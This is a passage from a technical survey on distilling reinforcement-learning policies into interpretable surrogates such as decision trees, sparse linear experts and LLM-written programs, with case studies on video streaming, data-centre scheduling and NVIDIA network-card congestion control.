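The teachers were ready-made networks from a public collection. They covered 16 tasks: eight small control problems such as cart-pole, four simulated robots, and four Atari games in which the policy receives a list of object positions instead of the screen image.

Kohler and colleagues fitted 15 kinds of student to these teachers: one linear policy, ten trees and four neural networks. The trees were plain or oblique, in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes. The networks apparently had two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units each. The comparison includes networks because the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argues that a person may find a compact network easier to understand than a very deep tree.

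### Unfolding

A program normally runs a saved policy by calling a software library, which does the arithmetic. Kohler and colleagues found that saved policies of the same type took almost the same time to run regardless of how many parameters they had, probably because the library's overhead outweighed the arithmetic. Timing policies this way also favours networks, since libraries handle whole layers at once.

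They therefore "unfolded" every policy, which means rewriting it as a plain Python program that spells out each operation and performs them one at a time. They then timed all the programs on the same model of processor. Here is their unfolded linear policy for Mountain Car, with the inputs renamed:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
none  = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
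right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
```

In this version of the task, the valley floor is at a position of about −0.5 and the car's velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07. Suppose the car is at the floor and moving right at 0.02. The score for pushing left is

$$0.969 \times (-0.5) - 30.830 \times 0.02 + 0.575 \approx -0.53$$

The other two scores follow in the same way, and so do those for a car moving left at the same speed:

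| Action | Moving right at 0.02 | Moving left at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | −0.53 | 0.71 |
| No push | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Push right | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The policy pushes right in the first case and left in the second, each time in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed. Comparing the second and third formulas shows that at the valley floor the policy stops pushing only above a velocity of 0.067, close to the maximum. A reader can't see any of this in the single library command.

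### Results

DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning on the control problems and the robots. The Atari experiments did not include cloning. The students almost always matched their teachers on the control problems, but on average they performed worse than their teachers on the robots and the Atari games.

The readability ranking depends on the measure. Trees rank higher than networks on running time, but on size in bytes a network can rank higher than a tree with a similar number of parameters. For Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs and four actions, a network with two hidden layers of four units can be written as 12 formulas and performs all 64 multiplications for each decision. A balanced tree of 128 nodes contains about 64 tests but performs only six or seven of them per decision.

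The model type with the best balance of return and readability varied by task. By both measures, it was a small network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong. Simpler policies sometimes did as well as complex ones or better. On Lunar Lander, Kohler and colleagues could simplify policies up to a point without losing return, and on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. They suggest that simplicity keeps the student from fitting noise. Another possible reason is poor fitting, because they trained the student networks with a library's default settings and repeated each Atari experiment only five times.

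None of the students solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Kohler and colleagues link this to the number of inputs, which was also the best predictor of running time and size across tasks. But an unfolded linear or neural program has at least one term per input, so more inputs make it longer and slower even if the task doesn't need them. Seaquest also has 18 actions, so a tree capped at 128 nodes has only a handful of leaves for each. A controller can also solve a task with a return far below what others have reached. HalfCheetah counts as solved at a return of 3,000, while the full-precision networks of Kresse and Lampert reached 11,500.

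These comparisons measure return but not action agreement, so they provide little evidence about monitors. One surrogate can earn a higher return than another but agree with the teacher less often. On Lunar Lander, a tree in *ReShap* agreed with one teacher in 78 per cent of states but earned 46 per cent of the teacher's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73 per cent of states and earned 198 per cent of the teacher's return.

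*ReShap* also shows that the performance of a linear model can depend on how its output is turned into an action. A single formula whose output is rounded to an action number earned almost nothing on the Atari game Road Runner, while logistic regression kept at least 90 per cent of the return of two teachers. A formula that treats action numbers as a scale works poorly because action 6 is not meaningfully halfway between actions 5 and 7.

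### Timing formal checks

Kohler and colleagues also timed formal checks, in which a solver looks for a state in a given region where the policy takes a given kind of action. For a lander, one query is whether any state close to the ground makes it thrust downwards. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the policy is safe in that respect.

The experiment used 500 random queries per task. The reported times cover only the queries for which the solver proved that no state satisfied the query. Solving time rose roughly exponentially with the network's running time and size, which supports using the smallest adequate network if somebody has to verify it. The experiment covered only networks, so it cannot show that trees are faster to verify. Trees also need different verification software, which might itself cause any difference in time. Random queries may be easier or harder than the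 ones a safety reviewer would ask.

### Does processor time stand in for a reader's effort?

The whole comparison assumes that a policy's running time indicates its simulatability, or how easily a person can work out by hand what it will do. The main support for this is that the timings of unfolded policies reproduce orderings from earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations and rated different sizes of the same model type differently. Timings of policies that still ran through the library did not distinguish between sizes.

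This support is limited because the earlier studies concerned classifiers, such as models that predict what a protein does, and their participants did not have to follow a controller through an episode. The two measures also disagree about trees and networks, yet Kohler and colleagues count both results as confirmation, one because it matches the user studies and the other because it matches Lipton's argument. When the measures point in opposite directions, almost any ordering would match some earlier work.

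They tested no new human subjects, and the operations that are slow for a processor are probably not the same ones that are hard for a person. The Mountain Car policy above takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. In plain Python, following a path of 14 tests through a tree would take about as long. A person could follow the 14 tests in under a minute but would need several minutes to do the multiplications with pencil and paper. Running time therefore probably understates how much easier trees are to follow than formulas. Renaming "pole angle" to "input 3" also makes a program much harder to follow without changing its running time. Size in bytes is an imperfect measure too, because standard Python layout indents each nested test by four more spaces, which adds bytes to a deep tree without making it harder to read.

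Two later studies timed people as they worked out which action a tree would choose. Qian and Zhao gave this task, set in Ms. Pac-Man, to 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* repeated the design with 50 participants. Each study used one tree and no other type of model, so neither can show whether running time predicts human effort across model types.

People can also follow the trees in these studies without understanding the policy. One path in *ReShap* takes action 7 if feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The features come from a neural network and have no names, so a participant could get every answer right and still not know whether Ms. Pac-Man was running from a ghost.

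These measures are most useful to an overseer for comparing policies of the same type with the same inputs. If one tree runs in half the time of another and is a quarter of the size, it is very likely easier to read. A small difference between a tree and a network is much weaker evidence about which is easier to read.

### Optimal trees of limited depth

The Kohler study fitted its trees with a standard program that chooses one test at a time, so better trees of the same size may exist. In an earlier paper than the one already discussed, Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the best possible tree of a fixed depth. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete list of the environment's states and the probability of every transition between them. It writes the problem as

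$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

where $x_{s,a}$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The condition on the right says that the visits to a state equal the episodes that start there, with probability $p_0(s)$, plus the arrivals from other states. Further conditions force the policy to be a tree: each node has exactly one test, each leaf has exactly one action, and $x_{s,a}$ is zero unless $a$ is the action of the leaf that state $s$ reaches. A general-purpose solver then improves the tree and, given enough time, proves that no better one exists.

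Vos and Verwer compared this with VIPER on 13 small tasks. Both methods produced trees of depth three, with at most seven tests, and VIPER had a perfect teacher. In these results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to prove the tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
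| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | not within 2 hours |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | not within 2 hours |

OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks, and its trees came close to the best possible return on eight. The large Frozen Lake task, in which the player crosses a slippery grid with holes in it, shows why imitation can fail. The perfect teacher often goes through the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the teacher there, even though the tree never reached that side, so it had too few left to avoid the holes on the left.

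The extra size of an exact copy is clearest in a three-dimensional navigation task. A tree that reproduces the best policy in every state needed 68 tests, while the OMDT tree earned the same return with seven. The smaller tree is enough for someone who only wants a good controller, but someone who wants to know what the original policy does in every state needs all 68 tests or a more compact kind of model.

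The method scales poorly. The solver's time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, as the tic-tac-toe result suggests, and a task such as cart-pole has infinitely many states unless the engineer rounds the inputs.

### Sparse mixtures of linear experts

Trees with a fixed action in each leaf work poorly for continuous control, so ORCAID puts a formula in each leaf instead. *SMOSE*, by Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, uses a similar idea without a teacher. Its policy has eight "experts", each with one linear formula per motor. A router scores the experts from the same inputs they use, and the highest-scoring expert controls the machine for that step. The router and experts are trained together with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and a penalty stops the router from choosing only a few experts. After training, the researchers distil the router into a set of small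 trees that show when each expert takes over.

SMOSE uses only its router and one expert at each step. The next table compares it with two ordinary networks trained by the same method. One has about as many parameters as SMOSE uses per decision, and the other is of standard size. Each figure is the average return of ten trained policies.

| Task | SMOSE | Small network | Large network | Parameters per decision, SMOSE / large network |
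|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,358 | 360 / 73,484 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,076 | 2,636 | 168 / 70,406 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,163 | 5,255 | 672 / 77,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 7,214 | 11,810 | 360 / 73,484 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.8 | −3.8 | 144 / 69,892 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 69 | 108 / 69,124 |

SMOSE keeps 97 per cent of the large network's return on Walker2d while using about 1/200 as many parameters per decision, but it keeps only 62 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah. The small network beats SMOSE on four of the six tasks. An engineer with a tight latency limit would therefore often do better with the small network, and the reason to choose SMOSE would be its readability.

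The policy, in which a router chooses an expert, is only partly readable. Vincze and colleagues interpret it in detail for Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Reacher has 11 inputs, so working out one action by hand takes 88 multiplications for the router and 22 for the chosen expert. The researchers drop the small weights, which leaves about 20 terms to calculate. This shortened version only approximates the policy, so an overseer would have to check its fidelity before relying on it.

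The meaning of the terms is also uncertain. Several experts appear to push the arm away from the target, and Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of them is building momentum for a later step. But torque turns a joint, and which way that moves the fingertip depends on how the arm is bent, so the sign of a weight alone doesn't show whether an expert pushes the arm towards the target or away from it.

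### Programs written by a language model

In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had large language models write the controller as a program. The model receives the rules of the task and a crude starting program. It edits the program, runs it on practice episodes and uses the results to make the next edit. The procedure keeps an edit only if the average score rises. The finished program runs without the language model on a separate set of test episodes.

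They tried ten language models on 27 tasks and scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204. Building times cover all 27 tasks, and test times cover the whole batch of test episodes:

| Controller | Continuous actions (16 tasks) | Discrete actions (11 tasks) | All tasks | Building time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23 hours | 96 s |
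| Program by GLM-5.3 | 0.618 | 0.864 | 0.718 | 38 hours | 110 s |
| Program by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.343 | 0.588 | 0.443 | 12 hours | 62 s |
| PPO network, two layers of 64 units | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5 hours | 147 s |

Five of the ten language models produced programs that outperformed PPO's networks on average. About three quarters of the best model's lead comes from the 11 tasks with discrete actions. On continuous control the lead is small, and PPO may be a weak baseline there. Vincze and colleagues list an average return of about 2,300 for PPO on HalfCheetah, compared with 11,810 for the large SAC network. Zheng and colleagues did not include SAC, and they trained each PPO network only once.

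The test times suggest that the programs are fast enough to test on a desktop computer, but do not establish that they are faster than the networks. The programs ran on an ordinary processor and the networks on a graphics card, which is poorly suited to a 64-unit network making one decision at a time. Total test time also depends on how long the episodes last.

Surrogates are far faster than the language model itself. When GLM-5.3 chose every push in cart-pole directly, it balanced the pole for all 500 steps, but the episode took 9.4 hours, or about 67 seconds per decision. The task has a control period of 20 milliseconds, so this was possible only because the simulator paused for each decision.

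A written program can still be slow. In one variation, Zheng and colleagues forced GLM-5.3 to keep revising for 30 rounds. The resulting programs scored slightly lower than the standard ones (0.709 against 0.718) and took 1,567 seconds to test instead of 110. A program may also contain loops whose length depends on the state, so an engineer has to find the worst-case running time as well as the average.

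Most of the improvement came from changing a program's structure. Structural changes raised the score about as often as changes to the numbers alone (33 and 35 per cent of attempts, respectively), but a typical successful one contributed 9.3 per cent of the total gain, compared with 1.4 per cent for a change to the numbers. A language model may help most with structural changes, since it can propose a new kind of rule instead of adjusting an old one.

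Zheng and colleagues call the language model a teacher but acknowledge that their method differs from ordinary distillation. The programs it produces aren't fitted to recorded actions, so they can replace a neural controller but give no information about one. They describe the programs as interpretable without testing whether readers can understand them.

### Pruning an extracted tree

Engineers can prune a large surrogate tree to make it smaller. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared three pruning methods on distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The first cuts off everything below a chosen depth. The second turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its training examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least-visited nodes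 first. After each cut, all three merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action.

The third method also measures the return after every cut and undoes the cut if the return is too low. The minimum for step $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\left(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\right)$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return after the previous step, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed per step, $\Phi$ is an absolute floor, and $\Gamma$ is the original return minus $\Delta$. Take a tree that earns 500, with an allowed loss of 10 per step and a floor of 450. The first cut has to leave at least 490. If it leaves 492, the next has to leave at least 482, and so on down to 450. The ceiling $\Gamma$ matters when a cut happens to raise the return to 520. The next minimum is then 490 instead of 510, so a lucky score doesn't block further cuts. When a batch of cuts fails, the program splits it in half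 and tries each half separately, which finds the essential nodes without testing every node alone.

On cart-pole, one pruning step cut a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. But pruning can't repair a poor starting tree. On HalfCheetah, the unpruned tree scored 5,023, compared with its teacher's 8,898.

Pruning rarely visited nodes may delete the surrogate's response to a rare emergency, because that response hardly affects the average return. This is a serious drawback for an overseer. The engineer can prevent the deletion by adding the dangerous states to the test and rejecting any cut that changes the surrogate's action in those states.

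### Reading a Pareto frontier

Ringer and Tokic record every step of the pruning, so the engineer has a range of trees to choose from. One tree *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The trees that no other tree dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. On a graph of return against size, no tree lies both above and to the left of a tree on the frontier.

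These are some of the steps for the version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust:

| Leaves | Return | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | yes |
| 887 | 226.9 | no, 769 leaves do better |
| 769 | 230.6 | yes |
| 654 | 219.0 | yes |
| 126 | 163.5 | no, 32 leaves do better |
| 33 | 194.1 | no, 32 leaves do better |
| 32 | 206.4 | yes |
| 31 | 168.2 | no, 29 leaves do better |
| 29 | 185.3 | yes |

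The tree with 32 leaves is smaller than the one with 126 and earns a higher return, so it is the better choice on those two measures. Between trees on the frontier, the engineer has to decide whether a higher return justifies a larger tree. Going from 32 leaves to 654 adds about 13 points of return but makes the tree twenty times as large. Most people who intend to read the tree would choose the one with 32 leaves, especially since Ringer and Tokic use the official threshold of 200 for solving this task.

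The frontier is less precise than such a table makes it look. Returns from the 32-leaf tree vary by about 90 points between episodes, so the drop from 206 to 168 with one fewer leaf may be partly chance. The best result of many noisy tests also tends to overstate how well a policy performs. To correct for this, Kohler and colleagues chose the best policy of each type and then ran it for 100 new episodes. An engineer should do the same with any tree she picks from a frontier.

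A frontier also depends on the measures and hardware used. If the engineer replaced return with action agreement, the 32-leaf tree might rank lower, because pruning checks only the return. The timings in the Kohler study apply to plain Python on one kind of processor. A chip that performs many multiplications at once could make a network faster than an oblique tree.

### Choosing under a latency limit

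A latency limit simplifies the choice because being faster than the limit requires has no benefit. The engineer discards every candidate whose worst-case latency, including the time to extract readable inputs, exceeds the limit, and ignores latency when comparing the rest. Combining speed, size and return into one score would be a mistake, because a surrogate could then rank first by finishing microseconds earlier, even though the machine would sit idle for that time.

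Suppose a controller has 5 microseconds to run on the 128 MHz microcontroller from the previous section. The tree of depth four qualifies, with a calculated maximum of about 3 microseconds. The tree of depth 18 needs up to 7 microseconds and the smallest cart-pole network of Cao and colleagues needs 10, so neither qualifies, however well it performs. With 20 milliseconds, all three qualify, and so does a much larger network.

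She then compares the remaining candidates by readability and by either return or agreement with the teacher, depending on the surrogate's job. Optimal trees, SMOSE policies and written programs are candidates only for replacing the teacher. If no candidate is both readable and accurate enough, a looser latency limit helps only if it allows a different type of model or better inputs. Otherwise she has to accept a larger surrogate or restrict it to the part of the state space she most needs to understand.

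## Surrogates deployed in network equipment

Network equipment often has only microseconds for each decision, so a learned controller may need a surrogate to keep up. Two projects measured the benefits and drawbacks of using one. Metis, released in October 2019, converts neural controllers for video streaming and data-centre traffic into decision trees. In July 2022, a team mostly from NVIDIA described a tree-based congestion controller that ran on the company's network cards.

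### How Metis builds a tree

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied Metis to two existing controllers. One of them, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality of online video by picking one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for each four-second chunk the player downloads. Its 25 inputs include recent download speeds and the amount of video the player has buffered. The return is a quality-of-experience score that falls when the video stalls or the bitrate fluctuates.

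AuTO schedules flows, the individual data transfers between machines in a data centre, so that they finish sooner. One of its neural networks sets the priority, maximum rate and path of each long flow. Another sets the thresholds used to sort short flows into priority queues.

Metis converts such a network in four steps:

1. Metis collects states and actions in a loop like DAgger's, except that the teacher takes control wherever the tree strays from its path. The loop continues until the tree follows the teacher closely.
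2. Metis resamples the record with VIPER's weights, which favour states such as a nearly empty reserve, where requesting a huge chunk causes a long stall.
3. Metis prunes the tree to a size the operator chooses.
4. The operator installs the tree in place of the network.

The pruning method, cost-complexity pruning, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{error} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}$$

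Suppose collapsing a branch of 11 leaves into one raises the error by 0.001. This removes ten leaves, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.0001. Raising $\alpha$ therefore makes the tree smaller. Unlike the method of Ringer and Tokic, this one never runs the pruned policy to check its return.

Building a tree takes less than a minute. Resampling is less important than it was in Pong. It improved the video score on 73 per cent of the recorded network conditions, but the median gain was 1.5 per cent. Meng and colleagues suggest that operators can skip it if they don't need the extra performance.

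### Small losses and large trees

Pensieve's tree had up to about 1,000 leaves before pruning and 200 afterwards, and its average score was within 0.6 per cent of the network's. AuTO's trees had 2,000 leaves each and performed within 2 per cent of the original. Both losses are much smaller than the improvements Meng and colleagues attribute to using neural networks, which were 14 per cent for Pensieve and up to 48 per cent for AuTO.

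The trees matched their teachers' actions less often than these figures might suggest. The Pensieve tree chose its teacher's bitrate in 84.3 per cent of cases, and AuTO's long-flow tree matched its teacher in 93.6 per cent. Most of the Pensieve tree's disagreements must therefore have little effect on performance, but the tree would be a poor way to predict Pensieve's next choice.

The trees are also too large to read in full. Meng and colleagues print only the top four layers of the video tree, which first divides cases by the bitrate of the previous chunk. Because of this split, they connected that input directly to the teacher network's output layer, and the retrained network scored 5.1 per cent higher on the test set. The top of a large tree can therefore be useful on its own, although it doesn't show what the policy does in any particular state.

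### A fault that the tree copied

Pensieve rarely chooses two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The surrogate tree behaved the same way, so in this case it faithfully reproduced Pensieve's fault.

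A count of the network's choices reveals the fault without a tree, and earlier researchers had already reported it. But the tree made the fault easier to repair. Correcting the network would have meant changing the reward and retraining for hours or days, with no assurance of success. Meng and colleagues instead added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data, until each made up about 1 per cent of it. The new tree scored about 1 per cent higher than the network on average. It was also a less faithful copy, so an overseer who wanted to study Pensieve would still need the old tree.

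### What AuTO gained from faster decisions

AuTO's neural network takes 62 milliseconds on average to produce a scheduling decision for a flow. Short flows finish before then, so AuTO schedules only the long ones individually. The surrogate decision tree cut the delay by a factor of 26.8, to about 2.3 milliseconds. On a data-mining workload, this allowed AuTO to individually schedule 33 per cent more flows, carrying 46 per cent more of the data.

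Meng and colleagues then let the tree schedule medium-length flows as well, although it had no training examples of them. Compared with the unmodified AuTO, average completion time improved by 4.4 per cent on the data-mining workload and 1.5 per cent on a web-search workload. The system improved because the tree, though slightly worse than its teacher at the same job, could make decisions that the teacher was too slow to make.

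Meng and colleagues also put the long-flow tree on a Netronome NFP-4000, a programmable network card, using about 1,000 lines of code. The tree took an average of 9.37 microseconds per decision on the card, about 6,600 times faster than the original 62 milliseconds. Replacing the neural network with a tree cut latency by a factor of 27, to 2.3 milliseconds, and moving the tree to the card cut it by a further factor of about 250. A balanced tree with 2,000 leaves needs only about 11 tests per decision, so most of the 2.3 milliseconds was probably software and communication overhead. They describe the card experiment as preliminary and report only its latency, not its effect on completion times.

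Decision latency hardly matters for Pensieve, which makes one decision per four-second chunk of video. Download time matters more, because the controller runs in the viewer's web browser. At 1,200 kilobits per second, the neural network adds 1,370 kilobytes and more than nine seconds to the page load, compared with 60 milliseconds for the decision tree.

### Congestion control on a network card

When several machines send data to the same receiver faster than its link can carry, packets queue in the switch. If the queue fills, the switch drops packets and the senders have to resend them. To prevent this, each sender's network card keeps adjusting its transmission rate.

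Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, worked with RL-CC, a neural policy trained in simulation. The card sends a probe packet and times its round trip, which gets longer as queues build up. The policy then multiplies the flow's rate by a number such as 0.9 or 1.1. Every flow has its own copy of the policy, which receives only that flow's round-trip times, rates and earlier actions. The reward at each step is

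$$r = -\left(\tau - \max(I-\beta,\,0)\,\sqrt{\text{rate}}\right)^2$$

where $I$ is the round-trip time divided by its value in an empty network, $\beta$ is the delay that the designers tolerate, and $\tau$ is a target they set. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the bracket is zero. If $N$ flows share a link of capacity $C$ equally, each has a rate of $C/N$, and this happens at

$$I = \beta + \tau\sqrt{N/C}$$

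With four times as many flows, the delay above $\beta$ should therefore double. In simulation, the trained policy followed this curve closely.

Fuhrer and colleagues allowed the policy about 2 microseconds of a roughly 10-microsecond round trip to make a decision. The network card, a ConnectX-6Dx, has small processors without floating-point arithmetic and only a few hundred bytes of memory for the policy. The original network had 2,753 parameters and did not fit. It included an LSTM layer, which carries a memory of earlier observations from one decision to the next. They shrank the network, stored its weights as integers and replaced its activation functions with lookup tables. Next they removed the LSTM layer and instead gave a small ordinary network a short window of past inputs. They then distilled that network into trees.

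| Policy | Operations per decision | Decision latency on the card |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM network, after shrinking | 2,600 | 450 µs |
| Small network | 200 | 17 µs |
| Boosted trees | at most 150 | 0.9 µs |

Only the trees meet the limit. The paper's advertised 500-fold reduction in decision time compares the trees with the LSTM network, but they were distilled from the small network. Distillation made decisions about 19 times faster, and replacing the LSTM with the small network accounts for the remaining factor of about 26.

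The 19-fold gain probably comes more from the kind of operation than from the number. The trees consist mostly of comparisons, which these processors handle easily, while the network needs multiplications and table lookups. The difference in operation counts is too small to explain the gain, because the small network performs only about a third more operations than the upper limit for the trees.

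### Boosted trees

Fuhrer and colleagues knew of Metis and tried a single decision tree first. A tree small enough for the card's memory performed poorly, though they give no figures. They then used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small trees whose outputs add up. After $t$ trees, the policy is

$$F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \alpha\,h_t(x)$$

where $x$ holds the inputs, $h_t$ is the newest tree and $\alpha$ is a step size. Each new tree learns to correct the error that the earlier ones leave. Suppose the teacher multiplies the rate by 0.90 in some state and the first tree gives 0.97. The second tree might contribute −0.05 in that state, which brings the total to 0.92, and the third −0.01, for 0.91.

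Adding the outputs of several small trees can produce many more distinct values than one tree with the same total number of leaves. Two trees with 16 leaves each can produce up to 256 different sums, while one tree with 32 leaves has 32 outputs. This suits a policy whose action is a continuous number. The final version used up to ten trees with a maximum depth of four.

### A slow exact policy against a fast approximate one

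The next table compares goodput, the useful data received as a share of link capacity, when many senders transmit to one receiver. In simulation, Fuhrer and colleagues gave both the small network and the trees a decision latency of 2 microseconds. The other tests used seven real cards connected to one switch, and each policy had its own latency.

| Test | Flows | LSTM network | Small network | Boosted trees |
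|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, equal latency | 64 | not given | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Simulation, equal latency | 512 | not given | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Simulation, equal latency | 2,048 | not given | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real cards | 16 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Real cards | 64 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Real cards | 128 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

With equal latency, the trees and the small neural network they approximate perform alike, and their packet delays differ by less than 2 per cent. On real cards with 64 flows, the trees keep 0.86 of the line rate and the neural network 0.31. The switch drops about 60,000 packets per flow under the neural network and fewer than two under the trees. The neural network does worse here even though it is the teacher and so has perfect fidelity by any measure. With 16 flows, however, it beats the trees by five points. Approximation may therefore reduce performance, an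 effect that shows when traffic is light enough for a slow policy to cope.

A rough calculation shows how delay causes this damage. Suppose each policy makes one decision per round trip and has to halve its sending rate. RL-CC typically multiplies the rate by about 0.90 when congestion begins and by 0.94 while it lasts, so halving takes 11 decisions. Each decision takes 10 microseconds for the probe plus the decision latency. The trees would need about 0.12 milliseconds in total, the small network 0.3 and the LSTM network 5. Meanwhile, the senders keep adding to the queue, and each decision responds to an outdated measurement. A slow policy may then keep cutting the rate after the queue has cleared, leaving the link partly idle.

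Latency alone does not explain all the results in the table, because the LSTM network is 26 times slower than the small network but performs about as well on the cards. Perhaps any delay beyond a certain point is equally harmful, or perhaps decisions for different flows have to wait for the same processor, which would also help explain why the collapse appears only with more flows. The simulator also differs from the real equipment in other ways. For example, it leaves out bottlenecks in the host computers. Running the trees on the cards with an artificial delay of 17 microseconds would have isolated the effect of latency, but Fuhrer and colleagues report no such test.

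Even so, the comparison shows that testing a policy state by state, or in a simulator that waits for each decision, can give the wrong ranking. An engineer should test every candidate with the latency it will have on the actual machine. The paper shows that the trees control traffic as well as the small network in simulation, but it reports no action agreement or average error for them, so it doesn't show how closely they copy the network's decisions.

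The team then compared the trees with two hand-written algorithms, DCQCN and Swift, on a cluster of 64 machines. In tests with many senders and one receiver, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput but much longer delays than the trees. When every machine sent to every other, the trees did better than DCQCN on both measures. In the largest test of that kind, DCQCN lost an average of 26.7 packets per flow, Swift 6.5 and the trees 1.2. The Swift figures come from the team's own version, since no official one was available. Both hand-written algorithms use rules that people can read, so an operator who chooses RL-CC gives up some readability for better control.

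### Whether ten trees are still readable

Each tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, so the policy's ten trees have up to 160 in total. A person can trace one decision by following ten paths of four tests and adding up the results, which might take a few minutes. Understanding the whole policy is much harder, because no leaf contains an action. A leaf that adds 0.03 to the rate multiplier can be part of a decision to speed up or slow down, depending on the other nine trees.

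An engineer could rewrite the sum as one ordinary tree, but that tree might be very large. Ten trees of depth four contain up to 150 tests. If those tests were split evenly between two inputs, they could divide the plane into 76 × 76 = 5,776 rectangles, each with its own action. *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, a paper from 2016, calls an ensemble interpretable if it has few enough such regions, for example fewer than ten. By that standard, even a single tree with 16 leaves would fail. At the other extreme, *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives the example of 500 trees of depth six, which take 32,000 rules to describe. RL-CC's trees are much closer to the readable end of this range.

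A computer can also analyse an ensemble that is too complicated for a person to read. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, call a model computationally interpretable if a program can explain its decisions efficiently. One kind of explanation establishes whether certain inputs fix the decision whatever values the others take. For RL-CC, an operator might ask whether a long round-trip time lowers the rate regardless of what happened before. The paper shows that such questions are generally intractable for large ensembles, even if every tree is tiny, but that a program can answer several of them efficiently when there are few trees. RL-CC's limit of ten trees therefore helps this kind of analysis more than its limit on depth does. The proofs describe how computing time grows, so they don't establish how long it would take to analyse ten trees.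 The paper treats human understanding as a separate matter.

Fuhrer and colleagues did not explain RL-CC by reading its trees. They gave the policy nine artificial combinations of a previous and a current network condition and recorded how it changed the rate:

| Previous condition | Now under-used | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-used | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
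| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The RL-CC policy speeds up when the link is under-used and slows down when it is congested. It reacts more strongly to a change than to a condition that persists. It cuts the rate by 10 or 11 per cent when congestion begins, but by only 6 per cent when congestion continues, whereas DCQCN cuts more aggressively the longer congestion lasts. RL-CC also slows down by 8 per cent when the link has just gone from under-used to on target. Fuhrer and colleagues interpret this as anticipating the other flows, which are probably speeding up too.

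The same results fit a simpler description. Let $c$ be the current condition and $p$ the previous one, with 1 for under-used, 0 for on target and −1 for congested. The formula

$$a \approx 1 + 0.10\,c - 0.05\,p$$

reproduces five of the nine values exactly and misses the others by at most 0.04. Nobody has tested it as a controller, but it shows how little the nine probes reveal about the trees. They cannot separate a policy that anticipates other flows from one that simply responds to the current delay and its latest change. Nor do they cover conditions between the nine points or longer histories.

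An engineer could have given the original neural network the same nine inputs, so the explanation does not depend on the trees. RL-CC is therefore good evidence that a surrogate can make a learned controller fast enough to use, but weak evidence that it makes the controller understandable. The trees do help an overseer who is willing to use software, because the complete policy is a short list of comparisons and additions that a program can check.

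### Work since 2022

NVIDIA does not appear to have made RL-CC a standard feature. *Congestion Control Infrastructure*, in NVIDIA's current documentation, lists two algorithms that customers can deploy directly: DCQCN and ZTR-RTT, which adds round-trip measurements to DCQCN. Customers can also run their own programs, so somebody may be using RL-CC or a similar policy privately.

Other researchers have looked for better network controllers without distilling a policy. Li, Cheng and Stoica (2026) describe using AI to evolve the code of a congestion-control algorithm, which shortened queues by 49 per cent on one benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Path Selection for Programmable Networks* (2025) describes a method simple enough to be trained and run inside a switch, so it needs no surrogate.

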